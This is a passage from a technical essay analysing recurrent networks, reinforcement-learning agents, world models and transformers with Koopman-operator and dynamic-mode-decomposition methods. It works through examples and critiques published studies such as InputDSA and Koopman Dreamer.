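The first term depends only on the state and the second only on the input. The mixed derivative of such a sum, taken once with respect to h and once with respect to u, is zero everywhere. For the tanh unit it is

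−2 w v tanh(s) (1 − tanh²(s)), with s = w h + v u,

which is zero only where s = 0. The exact model therefore can't exist, however large the dictionary is. The same argument applies to any unit in a larger network that receives both recurrent signals and external input.

Recoding the input doesn't help because the proof already holds for any function G of the input. When the inputs are words, the most general G gives each word its own column of B, and the words' contributions still add.

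One can also calculate a minimum error. For w = 2 and v = 1, the next states from h = 0 and h = 0.5 under u = 0 and u = 1 are as follows.

| | u = 0 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0 | 0.762 |
| h = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.964 |

If a prediction is the sum of a function of h and a function of u, raising the input from 0 to 1 changes it by the same amount in both rows. The actual changes are 0.762 and 0.202, which differ by 0.56. The errors in the four predictions must account for this difference, so at least one prediction is off by 0.14 or more. More data or a richer dictionary can't lower this minimum.

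There is one apparent escape. Taking x = w h + v u, the value before the tanh, as the state makes the input additive:

x(t+1) = w tanh(x(t)) + v u(t+1).

But the dictionary then has to contain tanh(x), whose next value is tanh(w tanh(x) + v u). Although the input enters the update of x additively, as required, tanh is then applied to the updated x, so the same product of the state's and the input's effects appears again.

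Bolager and colleagues avoid the mismatch by building a different network, whose next state is a linear combination of tanh functions of the old state plus a linear combination of tanh functions of the input. This design lets them use standard methods for controlling linear systems. Their proof that the predictions can become arbitrarily accurate covers networks without inputs, and they limit the Koopman theory for controlled systems to linear systems.

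An approximate DMDc model of a tanh or gated network may still be useful, especially when the state stays in a region where the units are nearly linear. But including the recorded input in the fit removes only the bias caused by correlated inputs. If the inputs are independent of one another and of the starting state, the additive input term does not change the fitted matrix A on average. This matrix still represents an average over inputs, which is why DMDc misses the parity unit's memory.

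### Matrices that depend on the input

Holding the input at each of its possible values gives the operator family, which Mezić and colleagues call the Koopman control family. Each member K_u turns an observable g into g(F(h, u)). If a single finite dictionary is closed under every member of the family, its evolution has the form

ψ(h(t+1)) = A(u(t)) ψ(h(t)),

with one matrix for each input value. Conversely, any dictionary that evolves in this way is closed under the whole family. The value after t steps is a product of matrices:

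ψ(h(t)) = A(u(t−1)) … A(u(1)) A(u(0)) ψ(h(0)).

This form represents the two-unit network exactly even when the input goes to the first unit. With the dictionary h₁, h₂, h₁², 1, the matrix is

| Next value of | h₁ | h₂ | h₁² | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | u |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁² | 1.8u | 0 | 0.81 | u² |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DMDc is the special case in which the input appears only in the column for the constant function. In a bilinear model, the input can appear anywhere in the matrix, but only to the first power, so A(u) = A₀ + u₁D₁ + u₂D₂ + …, where u₁, u₂, … are the entries of u. The matrix above fits this form if u² is treated as a second input.

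One observable, s, is enough for the parity unit because its rule, s(t+1) = (1 − 2u(t)) s(t), is already bilinear, with A(u) = 1 − 2u. A least-squares fit that includes the product s·u recovers the rule exactly from sequences in which DMDc finds no structure.

A bilinear model has many more coefficients to fit than DMDc. With n observables and m inputs, it has n + m + nm per row. For 256 units and word vectors of length 50, that is 13,106, compared with 306 for DMDc.

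A tanh network doesn't have an exact finite model of this kind either when its input can take any value in an interval. For the single unit, tanh(2h + u) would have to be a linear combination of the same N dictionary functions for every u, so the functions given by any N + 1 values of u would be linearly dependent. But they are linearly independent, because tanh(2h + u), extended to complex h, becomes infinite at different points for different values of u. The advantage of A(u) is that its error can shrink as the dictionary grows, whereas the additive model's error can't fall below a fixed level.

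To measure how nearly a dictionary closes under the whole family, Mezić and colleagues treat the input as an extra part of the state that never changes:

(h, u) → (F(h, u), u).

This system is autonomous, so invariance proximity, the worst-case relative error over one step, applies to its operator. The operator's spectrum is less informative because every function of u alone is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1.

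Mezić and colleagues compared four models on two physical systems, a damped Duffing oscillator with an external force and a motor in which 2 tanh(u cos u), where u is the input, multiplies the state. "All products" in the table means that the model multiplies every observable of the state by every function in a separate dictionary for the input. "Selected products" limits this to six observables of the state. The numbers are average distances between predicted and true states in free-running tests from ten starting states.

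| Model | Oscillator, median | Oscillator, worst | Motor, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DMDc) | 1.06 | 2.11 | 0.276 |
| Bilinear | 0.52 | 1.62 | 0.272 |
| All products | 0.55 | 2.98 | 0.011 |
| Selected products | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.012 |

The force enters the oscillator's equations additively, yet the linear model has about twice the median error of the bilinear one. This agrees with the exact condition, because the force changes the velocity, the velocity changes the position, and the cubic term depends on the position. On the motor, the bilinear model is hardly better than the linear one, because it can multiply the state by u but not by the function of u in the motor's equations.

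Adding more products does not always reduce the error. On the oscillator, the model with all the products has the second-lowest median error but the highest worst-case error. All four models do worst from the same starting state, and Mezić and colleagues attribute the size of the error there to poorly constrained coefficients. This ranking is only suggestive because it is based on ten starting states.

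### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to the symbols it reads. In *Analog and Symbolic Computation through the Koopman Framework*, Caravelli and Delvenne (2025) represent such a machine inside a continuous system. They divide the system's state space into one region for each machine state, and each region has an observable that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside.

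In their two-state example, the symbol a always leads to state 1 and the symbol b always leads to state 0. The machine thus remembers the last symbol. Let g₀ and g₁ be the observables for the two regions. After a, the new g₀ is 0 and the new g₁ is g₀ + g₁, which is always 1. The matrices are

A(a) with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)
A(b) with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).

Every finite automaton has an exact model like this, in which each column of each matrix contains a single 1. The matrices completely describe the computation, and one can read the transition rules directly from them.

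Applying this to a trained network requires dividing its hidden states into regions so that, for each input symbol, all the states in a region move to the same region. The model then tracks exactly which region the network is in, but not where the state lies within it. The observables are discontinuous at the region boundaries, so this doesn't conflict with the theorem that continuous observables can't separate several stable memories in a finite-dimensional linear model.

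Caravelli and Delvenne also associate a halting state, which the machine never leaves, with an eigenvalue of 1. But suppose that an input-driven machine enters state 1 at the first a and then stays there whatever it reads. The observable g₁ changes from 0 to 1 when that a arrives, so it satisfies the eigenfunction equation only after the machine has halted. Caravelli and Delvenne acknowledge that the equation may fail outside the halting region. In an autonomous system, one can use the whole basin of states that eventually halt, but here whether a state belongs to that basin depends on symbols that the machine hasn't read yet.

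### Why separate eigenvalues are not enough

With one matrix, the eigenvalues determine whether a component lasts. With several, they may not, as the pair of alternating Jacobians showed earlier. Let the input choose between

M with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5)

and its transpose Mᵀ, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so under either constant input every state eventually dies away. But the product M Mᵀ has rows (4.25, 1) and (1, 0.25), and its larger eigenvalue is 4.49. If the input alternates, the state grows by a factor of 4.49 every two steps.

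M feeds the second coordinate into the first with a weight of 2, and Mᵀ feeds the first into the second. When either matrix is applied repeatedly, activity that has been transferred once can't be transferred again, and it shrinks. Alternating the two matrices passes activity back and forth and amplifies it each time. Long-run growth therefore depends on the order and timing of the inputs.

| Input sequence | Typical factor per step |
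|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 |
| Switching every 10 steps | 0.72 |
| Independent fair coin flips | 1.31 |
| Alternating every step | 2.12 |

No sequence makes vectors grow faster than alternation does, because 2.12 is also the most that either matrix can stretch a vector in one step. This maximum stretch is the matrix's largest singular value. If it is below 1 for every input, all products of the matrices shrink vectors, which eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude don't guarantee.

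Eigenvalues remain informative when the matrices share eigenfunctions. A shared eigenfunction follows

φ(h(t+1)) = λ(u(t)) φ(h(t)),

so each input has its own multiplier, and the multipliers can be combined in any order. The parity unit has λ(u) = 1 − 2u, and the simplified GRU unit from earlier has λ = 0.99 for most words and 0.1 for full stops. Some layers in language models have diagonal matrices A(u) and so have this property by design. M and Mᵀ share no eigenfunction. The function that M halves at each step is the second coordinate, and Mᵀ halves the first.

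A single operator could instead map an observable g(h) to g(F(h, u)), which depends on both the state and the input. This operator maps functions of the state into a larger space, so the eigenvalue equation is undefined, just as a matrix with three columns and six rows has no eigenvalues. For the same reason, Abudia, Rosenfeld and Kamalapurkar (2025), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition of Control-affine Systems*, use singular values and singular functions for continuous-time systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u.

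Abudia and colleagues prove that their estimate of the operator converges if f and g are polynomials and the data are rich enough. The resulting model can predict the response to new inputs. But a singular value can't be raised to a power to give a memory horizon, because it measures the strength of a pairing between an input function and a different output function.

### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithmic growth rate along a particular input sequence. For a starting vector d, it is the limit, as t grows, of

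(1/t) ln |A(u(t−1)) … A(u(0)) d|.

Under a constant input, the largest exponent is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue modulus. Under changing inputs, a negative exponent χ gives a typical memory horizon of ln(ε)/χ. For M and Mᵀ under fair coin flips, the exponent is ln 1.31, or about 0.27. For the simplified GRU unit, it is ln 0.883, or about −0.124, which gives the 37-word horizon found earlier.

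The average of M and Mᵀ has a largest eigenvalue of 1.5. This is the growth rate of the expected state, and it exceeds the typical rate, as with the GRU unit.

An exponent also depends on which matrices one multiplies. For the single unit that stores a bit, with little input, the product of Jacobians near either memory has an exponent of about ln 0.17, or −1.8, whereas a dictionary containing the steep function tanh(50h) gives an exponent close to zero. (If the dictionary includes the constant function, one exponent is always at least zero and may be uninformative.)

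Exponents give the time scale of an eigenvalue but not its angle, so they do not describe rotation. They also average over the sequence, so a network that forgets mainly at full stops may have the same exponent as one that forgets steadily. For short texts, plotting the growth of the product word by word is more useful than estimating a long-run limit.

### Spectra that depend on time

Maćešić, Črnjarić-Žic and Mezić (2018), in *Koopman Operator Family Spectrum for Nonautonomous Systems*, keep the eigenvalues but let them depend on time. Their operator has two time labels, s and t, and turns an observable into its value at time t for a state that starts at time s. In the finite model it corresponds to the product of all the matrices between those times. An eigenfunction then satisfies

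φ(h(t)) = λ(t, s) φ(h(s)),

which relates the two ends of the interval and leaves the steps between them free.

For the alternating matrices, a two-step interval gives a largest eigenvalue of 4.49, or 2.12 per step, while a three-step interval gives 4.25, or 1.62 per step. Two-step intervals have the same eigenvalues whether they begin with M or Mᵀ, but their eigenfunctions differ. Each result is exact for its own interval, but multiplying the eigenvalues of neighbouring intervals doesn't generally give the eigenvalues of the combined interval. An analyst can therefore follow how the spectrum changes during a sequence, but has no fixed set of components to track.

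Estimating such a spectrum from a short sliding window can also give wrong results. Maćešić and colleagues warn of significant errors when a system changes continuously. For example, suppose a signal of constant size rotates by 30, then 32, then 34 degrees. The four recorded values are the cosines of 0, 30, 62 and 96 degrees. Fitting a two-delay model to these values gives a pair of eigenvalues of modulus 1.05, so the signal appears to grow by 5% per step when only its rotation is speeding up.

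A smoothly varying sensor signal may stay nearly constant for enough steps for a window to work. Text usually won't, since the matrix can change completely at each word. With a trained network, it is safer to compute the matrices from the model and multiply them.

### Switching by state instead of by input

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) take a different approach in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. Their linear model changes with the network's state. An auxiliary network looks at the current state and proposes a nearby fixed point e. With the reference input set to zero, the next state is approximately

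h(t+1) = e + J_h(e) (h(t) − e) + J_u(e) u(t),

where J_h and J_u are the derivatives of the recurrent network with respect to its state and input, both taken at e.

Smith and colleagues train the recurrent network, the auxiliary network and the switching model together. Both the recurrent network and the switching model have to solve the task, and training penalises them when the linearisation point e isn't a fixed point and when their states disagree. This removes the need to search for fixed points separately and to choose which one to linearise around. It also counters the accumulation of errors seen in the linearised sentiment networks. The switching model closely followed the recurrent network on the two tasks tested, the three-bit memory task and a task that required integrating one of two signals depending on context.

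Each step is linear in u, but the effect of an input can depend on the state through J_u(e). In the parity unit, for example, +1 and −1 are both fixed points under zero input, and J_u(e) = −2e. If the auxiliary network always outputs the current state as e, the model gives s(t+1) = s(t) − 2s(t)u(t), which is exactly the unit's update rule.

The simplified GRU unit is harder to model by linearisation. If the candidate value is zero, the unit's only fixed point under zero input is at 0, where the derivative with respect to the input is also zero. A model linearised there cannot capture the effect of full stops. It can do so only if the auxiliary network outputs slow points along the trajectory, which increases the penalty slightly. A matrix A(u) represents the unit exactly, with one multiplier for each kind of word.

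Like fixed-point analysis, the switching model gives a set of identifiable states, with eigenvalues and input directions at each. The eigenvalues still describe behaviour only near one point. Once the state moves between points, the matrices have to be multiplied in order, as they do when the input causes the switching. The method also can't be applied unchanged to a network that has already been trained, because its penalties shape the recurrent network during training. The resulting network may therefore solve the task in a more linear way than one trained without them.

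## Networks driven by an environment

An agent's hidden state determines its action, the action changes the environment, and the environment supplies the agent's next input. In this closed loop, recording the inputs may not be enough to separate the network's dynamics from the environment's.

In the simplest case, each input to a linear unit is a fixed multiple of its state, u(t) = k h(t). Substituting this into h(t+1) = a h(t) + b u(t) gives

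h(t+1) = (a + b k) h(t).

If a = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 0.4, the state is multiplied by 0.9 at every step. With the same k, this also happens if a = 0.9 and b = 0, so that the input has no effect, or if a = 0.1 and b = 2. No amount of data from this loop can distinguish the three cases. DMDc returns a = 0.78 and b = 0.31, the pair with the smallest a² + b² among those that fit the data.

The value 0.9 correctly describes the agent in its environment, but it does not measure the network's own memory. The environment keeps feeding any disturbance to the unit's state back into it, so the disturbance takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its original size. Without that feedback, it takes 7 steps.

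### Separating the network from the loop

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, usually choose their actions partly at random. Some of this randomness reaches the next observation, so that u(t) = 0.4 h(t) + e(t), where e is noise. Suppose that h starts at 1 and the noise is +0.1 and then −0.1. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and the next states are 1.0 and 0.8. The fit must satisfy

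1.0 = a + 0.5 b
0.8 = a + 0.3 b,

which gives b = 1 and a = 0.5. A fit to the states alone would still approach 0.9, because the noise is independent of the current state.

The exploration noise has to be large enough to estimate b precisely. If unrecorded disturbances with standard deviation σ_w also affect the state, the standard error of b after n steps is about σ_w / (σ_e √n), where σ_e is the standard deviation of the exploration noise. When the two are equally large, 400 steps give a standard error of 0.05. When the exploration noise is a tenth as large as the disturbances, the same precision takes 40,000 steps. A network running in software has no unrecorded disturbances, but the part of its update that a linear model can't represent has a similar effect. Evaluating an agent by always taking its most probable action removes the randomness that helps estimate b.

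Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, recommend adding white noise to the input or occasionally giving the system a large kick. They tested the noise on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, under feedback control. They then replaced the feedback with a periodic input that was not in the data used for fitting. The model fitted with inputs predicted the response correctly, but the one fitted without them did not.

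*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that, for a class of linear systems with noise, a controller that is complex enough or responds slowly enough makes the system identifiable without added noise. For example, let the environment respond one step late, so that u(t) = 0.4 h(t−1). Starting from h = 1 with no previous activity, the inputs are 0 and 0.4 and the next states are 0.5 and 0.65, which again gives a = 0.5 and b = 1. Without further disturbances, however, the loop soon settles into a single decaying component, after which the input is again a fixed multiple of the state.

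Feedback also causes a problem for methods that use windows of several steps. A disturbance early in the window changes the state and hence the later inputs, so the inputs become correlated with the noise. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that standard subspace methods assume no such correlation. For closed loops, the paper requires an external signal that excites the system well and a delay of at least one step.

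Another option is to use existing knowledge of the loop. Dahdah and Forbes (2023), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, fit the controlled system and the whole loop together, given a known controller. They tried this on a rotary inverted pendulum, which is unstable without control. For a trained network, the network is the system being studied and the environment acts as the controller. In the one-unit example, someone who knew both b and k could subtract b k from 0.9 to get a = 0.5.

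With an artificial agent, the simplest solution is to cut the loop by recording the observations from one run and replaying them to the same network, starting from a different hidden state. In the linear unit, the difference between the two runs then halves at each step, as in the earlier twin runs. If each run stays connected to its own copy of the environment, the difference shrinks only to 0.9 of its size per step. Comparing the two rates shows how much of the persistence depends on the environment.

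### The spectrum of the whole loop

Sometimes the relevant spectrum is that of the closed loop formed by the network and its environment. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained networks to push a mass to a target position and hold it there, given the mass's position but not its velocity. For a linear version, they stacked the environment's state x and the network's hidden state h into one vector and derived a matrix P that advances both.

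Early in training, the recurrent weights have little effect, so Ger and Barak set them to zero in this part of the analysis. The network then has no memory, so all its own eigenvalues are zero. The two nonzero eigenvalues of P are 1 ± √σ, where σ measures the overlap between the input and output weights. Training makes σ slightly negative, so the network pushes against the current displacement. With σ = −0.04, for example, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with a modulus of about 1.02. The mass oscillates with a period of about 32 steps, and the amplitude grows by about 2% per step.

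The error then plateaus until the network learns to infer velocity, which is when the dominant eigenvalues of P move inside the unit circle. Ger and Barak conclude that the stages of learning are visible in the eigenvalues of the coupled system, rather than in those of the network alone. They also trained an identical network to imitate a trained one on random inputs. Its imitation error fell steadily, but when they connected it to the mass partway through training, its performance got sharply worse before it recovered.

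Larger agents can also have rhythms that their networks would not produce alone. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents in mazes and simple video games. The agents used plain recurrent networks, GRUs, or Mamba (a newer recurrent design). When an episode ended, the environment restarted but the agent kept its hidden state. Once an agent had adapted to a task, its hidden state went around a closed curve once per episode and returned to it after a small disturbance.

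Li, Wu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the repeated episodes, which produce a nearly periodic stream of observations. The network is contracting near the cycle (it shrinks differences between states), and its activity follows the rhythm of the observations. A matrix fitted to such a recording would have eigenvalues of modulus close to 1, as in the example of the unit that received a cosine with period 8. These eigenvalues would reflect how often the task restarts rather than how long the network retains information.

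### InputDSA

InputDSA, by Huang and colleagues, is the most developed method for comparing driven networks. Dynamical Similarity Analysis compares only the matrices fitted to the states, and InputDSA extends it by also comparing how the inputs affect the states.

Estimating the input matrix B is difficult when a recording omits part of the system. Suppose that one records o but not q:

o(t+1) = 0.5 o(t) + q(t) + u(t)
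q(t+1) = 0.8 q(t) + u(t).

Eliminating q gives

o(t+1) = 0.5 o(t) + u(t) + u(t−1) + 0.8 u(t−2) + 0.64 u(t−3) + …

The input affects o directly only through u(t). The later terms pass through q, and their sizes depend on q's eigenvalue, 0.8, but DMDc with delays assigns all of them to B. So two networks with the same input weights but different internal dynamics would appear to receive their inputs differently.

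Huang and colleagues avoid this with subspace DMDc, which estimates the missing state before fitting A and B. The method divides each stretch of the recording into a past and a future. It removes the part of the future measurements explained by future inputs, then finds the part of the remainder that past measurements and inputs predict. The past carries information about this remainder only through the state, so a singular value decomposition of the predictable part gives an estimate of the state at each step. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives A and B.

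To compare two networks, InputDSA uses the matrix

K = [B, AB, A²B, …],

whose blocks are the state's responses one, two, three and more steps after a brief input. The distance is the smallest value of ‖C K₁ − K₂‖² over all rotations and reflections C. There is a formula for the best C, so this takes about a millisecond instead of the second or so that the original DSA needs. The same C then gives separate distances for the state matrices, ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖², and for the input matrices, ‖C B₁ − B₂‖².

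When the inputs can't reach every component, the combined distance can be zero even if no rotation or reflection turns one system into the other, contrary to what Huang and colleagues state. Suppose one network has two separate units with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9, another has two with 0.5 and 0.2, and the input goes only to the first unit of each. The second unit never responds to the input, so K is the same for both networks and the combined distance is zero. The separate state distance is 0.49, so it does reveal the difference.

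The simulation described earlier combined two sets of internal dynamics with two sets of input weights and recorded two of 20 variables. The silhouette scores were as follows.

| Method | Grouping by internal dynamics | Grouping by input weights |
|---|---|---|
| DMD | 0.60 | not estimated |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Recording the inputs improved the state comparison only slightly unless the method also accounted for the unrecorded variables. Subspace DMDc still distinguished the input weights in systems of up to 1,000 variables when only two were recorded. But the test was fairly easy, because Huang and colleagues drew the two sets of input weights from distributions with different spreads. The inputs were also noise, independent of the state, so the scores don't show how well the method works in a closed loop.

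### Substitute inputs

Neuroscientists rarely know the exact input to a brain region, so Huang and colleagues tested substitutes for it. In the simulation, they corrupted the inputs in ten ways, including added noise, smoothing and missing values. The resulting distances generally correlated above 0.75 with the correct ones, even when the error was nearly as large as the input.

They also trained networks to control a simulated limb with four muscles and compared each network with itself at 20 points in training. Replacing the true observations with the network's own actions, the limb's position or other task variables hardly changed the pattern of state distances. Even random numbers worked well. The input distances depended more on the choice of replacement, and combining actions with position gave good results.

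The method also worked with random numbers in place of the inputs, which weakens the case that it had removed the inputs' effect. Random numbers carry no information about the state, so this fit is effectively the same as one without inputs. If it gives the same pattern of distances, the inputs either had little effect on the comparison or distorted every fit in a similar way.

Stable distances also don't guarantee correct eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues derive the bias that noisy inputs cause in a one-variable DMDc fit. For the earlier unit, with a = 0.5, b = 1 and an input correlation of 0.9, their formula gives the following values.

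| Recorded input | Fitted eigenvalue | Implied memory horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 7 steps |
| With noise of a tenth of its variance | 0.64 | 10 steps |
| With noise of equal variance | 0.88 | 35 steps |
| Replaced by random numbers | 0.966 | 131 steps |

A substitute input may therefore be good enough for ranking networks by similarity but not for estimating how long they remember.

### Agents that track a smell

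Huang and colleagues then applied InputDSA to a closed loop. They trained 15 simulated flies to find the source of an odour in a turbulent wind. Each fly's plain recurrent network received the local odour concentration and two components of the wind direction, and set how fast the fly moved and turned. The team compared the five best flies, which found the source in 20% to 65% of 200 trials, with the five worst, which never found it.

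The best agents had similar input-driven dynamics, which differed clearly from those of the worst agents. The internal dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups. The singular values of B also fell off more slowly in the best agents, so their inputs directly drove more dimensions of the hidden state. Huang and colleagues conclude that success in this task depends heavily on quick responses to wind and odour.

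Finding no significant difference between two groups of five isn't strong evidence that their internal dynamics were the same. The closed loop could also explain the difference in B. An agent that never finds the source probably spends less time in the odour plume, so its recordings contain less information about how it responds to odour. Replaying the same observations to all the agents would test whether their networks process inputs differently, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

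Their analysis of rats making decisions avoids this difficulty. The rats listened to clicks from two sides and turned toward the side with more. Since the clicks came from speakers, the rats' brain activity couldn't affect them. After the estimated moment when a rat committed to a choice, the fitted internal dynamics decayed more slowly and the inputs had less influence. A measure of how strongly inputs can drive the state fell by a median of 48%. The DMDc fits showed no similar changes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the unrecorded neurons.

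InputDSA has several acknowledged limits. It assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may misrepresent inputs that multiply the state, as in gated units. The inputs must vary enough to excite every relevant component. Separating state from input becomes difficult or impossible when the two are synchronised or when the input is a linear function of the state.

### Fitting the environment instead of the network

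Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, also applied DMDc to trained agents, but modeled the environment's state, such as the position and speed of a cart, with the agent's actions as inputs. The model contains no hidden states, so it could equally describe an agent without a recurrent network.

Redman used three standard tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm above a line) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). He trained 25 agents per task with each of two common algorithms, PPO and A2C. At several points in training, he recorded 100 trials per agent and fitted A and B with a few delays. He measured stability by the largest eigenvalue modulus of A. He measured controllability, or how many directions the actions can influence, by the rank of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …] divided by its maximum.

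Better agents had higher controllability on Acrobot and LunarLander, but the level of stability associated with success varied by task. On CartPole, PPO performed better than A2C and had a largest eigenvalue closer to 1. On Acrobot, good agents had smaller eigenvalues, which Redman attributes to the need for a brief, energetic movement to throw the arm upward.

The most interesting case was A2C on CartPole. The reward hardly changed during the first 1,000 training epochs, but stability and controllability both increased toward the end of that period. When Redman trained the agents for another 1,000 epochs, the reward began to rise and had improved greatly by epoch 1,600. He suggests that the two measures could reveal progress that the reward doesn't yet show. This is only one combination of task and algorithm, though, and the measures would be useful for prediction only if they didn't also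 increase when no improvement follows.

The meaning of the changing eigenvalues is less clear. The physics of CartPole is the same throughout training, so a model that perfectly separated the environment from the agent would give the same A every time. The fitted A can change because the agent visits different states, where a linear approximation of the physics is different. It can also change because the agent chooses its actions from the state, so A may absorb some of the agent's feedback, as in the one-unit example. Both changes reflect the agent's behaviour, but neither measures a network's memory. Redman notes that he tested only fully observed, deterministic environments with a few discrete actions, and fitted models at only a few points in training.

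### Reservoirs with fixed weights

Mai and Clarke (2026) compared 100 echo state networks in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*. The recurrent weights of such a network, or reservoir, are random and fixed, and only the part that reads its state is trained. Some reservoirs had wiring patterns found in brain networks, and others had unstructured wiring. Each reservoir served as the memory of an agent controlling a simulated body that hopped, walked or swam.

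Mai and Clarke compared the ten best reservoirs with the ten worst and report that, as in the odour task, the best had similar dynamics while the worst differed widely. They call this convergence, but the reservoirs' recurrent weights are fixed, so training can't have made them more alike. Either some reservoirs suit the task better, or successful agents move in similar ways and so drive their reservoirs through similar states. The evidence is the pattern in the distance matrices, for which they report no statistical test.

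Differences in wiring didn't predict differences in performance. Average returns on the hopping task ranged from 221 to 3,010, but across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the correlation between difference in wiring and difference in return never exceeded 0.012 in magnitude on any task. Mai and Clarke trained only one agent per reservoir, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wiring from random variation in training.

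Subspace DMDc was numerically unstable on the reservoirs and produced distances above a million, so they used ordinary DMDc. That was reasonable because they had recorded every unit. However, their inputs included the agent's previous action, which depends on the reservoir's earlier state, so the closed-loop problem remained. InputDSA also failed to give useful comparisons when they drove the reservoirs with a single chaotic signal. They attribute this to the input's low dimension.

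### Building the spectrum into the model

One can design a network with a known spectrum instead of estimating the spectrum after training. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent learns partly from sequences that the world model generates without new observations, so small errors can accumulate.

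The model is based on DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this type, but has a different recurrent update. Its hidden state consists of pairs of numbers. At each step, the model rotates each pair by a learned angle and multiplies it by a learned radius kept between two fixed limits. Together these operations form a matrix, A, whose eigenvalues follow directly from the learned angles and radii. The model then adds a linear effect of the action, a bilinear term that lets that effect depend on the hidden state, and a correction from a separate random state. Finally, it applies a scaled tanh to keep the result bounded.

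Koopman Dreamer scored higher than DreamerV3 on eight of nine simulated movement tasks. In a test of drone navigation among obstacles, it reached the target in 73.8% of 240 episodes, compared with 53.8% for DreamerV3. Li, Zhang and colleagues evaluated only one trained copy of each method there, so the difference may be partly due to chance in training.

They also trained six versions of the drone model, each with a different upper limit on the radius, and measured prediction errors after 64 imagined steps. The table shows four of them.

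| Largest learned radius | Memory horizon of A | Error in the hidden state | Most accurate version for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.849 | 28 steps | 0.014 | the hidden state |
| 0.881 | 36 steps | 0.023 | velocity and distance sensors |
| 0.943 | 78 steps | 0.052 | reward and position relative to the target |
| 1.026 | none (grows) | 2.27 | none |

The shortest memory made the hidden state easiest to predict, but the network discarded information needed to predict the environment. The constraint thus directly controls the balance between forgetting errors and keeping information, which is hard to control in an ordinary recurrent network.

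These horizons are calculated from A alone, and Li, Zhang and colleagues state that the constraint doesn't guarantee stability for the full model. When the model imagines a sequence, the hidden state determines the random state, and the two together determine the action. The random state and the action then affect the next hidden state, so this is again feedback of the form a + b k. If this feedback added 0.1 to a radius of 0.881, the horizon would grow from 36 steps to about 240.

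In a smaller test on one set of obstacles, removing the limits on the radius left the success rate about the same but lowered the average return by 20% and made the drone's actions much less smooth. Removing the bilinear term reduced the success rate to 8.8%.

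## Language models reading prompts and generating text

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of these tokens is an outside input. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it has just computed. Each drawn token becomes the next input, so the model is in a closed loop while it writes. Looped models apply the same group of layers repeatedly to a fixed prompt before they produce a token, and this process is autonomous.

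An eigenvalue of 0.9 would mean different things depending on how the model is running. When a model reads a prompt, it would describe how fast a word's effect fades as other words arrive. When the model generates text, it would describe how long a disturbance lasts when the text can change in response. In a looped model, it would describe how many passes the result needs to settle.

### Why a transformer's hidden state is incomplete

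Most language models are transformers, which have no recurrent state of the usual kind. At each layer, the model stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. For a later token, it compares that token's query vector with the stored keys and averages the values, weighted by how well the keys match. This operation is called attention. The token's hidden state contains the result, but for the next token the model reads the stored vectors again with a different query.

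Two prompts can lead to the same hidden state and then diverge, even if the next token is the same. Suppose two earlier tokens have the same keys in both prompts, but their values are 1 and 3 in one prompt and 2 and 2 in the other. A token that attends equally to both earlier tokens gets an average of 2 in either prompt. If the next token attends only to the first, it gets 1 in one prompt and 2 in the other. No function of the current hidden state and the next token can predict both results.

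A transformer's complete state is its cache of stored keys and values, which grows with every token. Reserving room for the longest allowed text would give the cache a fixed size, but the eigenvalues would still provide little information about memory. The model copies each stored number unchanged from step to step, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 whether or not any later token uses that number. A transformer can go thousands of tokens without using a name and then reproduce it exactly, so its memory doesn't fade at a fixed rate.

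### DMDIntel: one matrix for each text

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, model a transformer's hidden states as h(t+1) = A h(t), with a separate matrix A for each text, although in their own equation for the transformer, each hidden state depends on all the tokens so far. They use A to find which words led a model to classify a text as it did.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B) on Amazon reviews, hateful posts and fake news headlines from Reddit. For each of 1,000 test texts per dataset, they recorded one vector per token from the feed-forward part of a chosen layer. The instructions that surround the text contribute to every vector, and this shared offset could appear as an eigenvalue near 1. To remove it, they ran the same template without a text and subtracted the resulting vector from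 each token's vector.

After fitting A, they score each token by how far it moves the recorded vector along the five leading modes:

s(t) = Σᵢ |(h(t) − h(t−1)) · vᵢ| / |vᵢ|.

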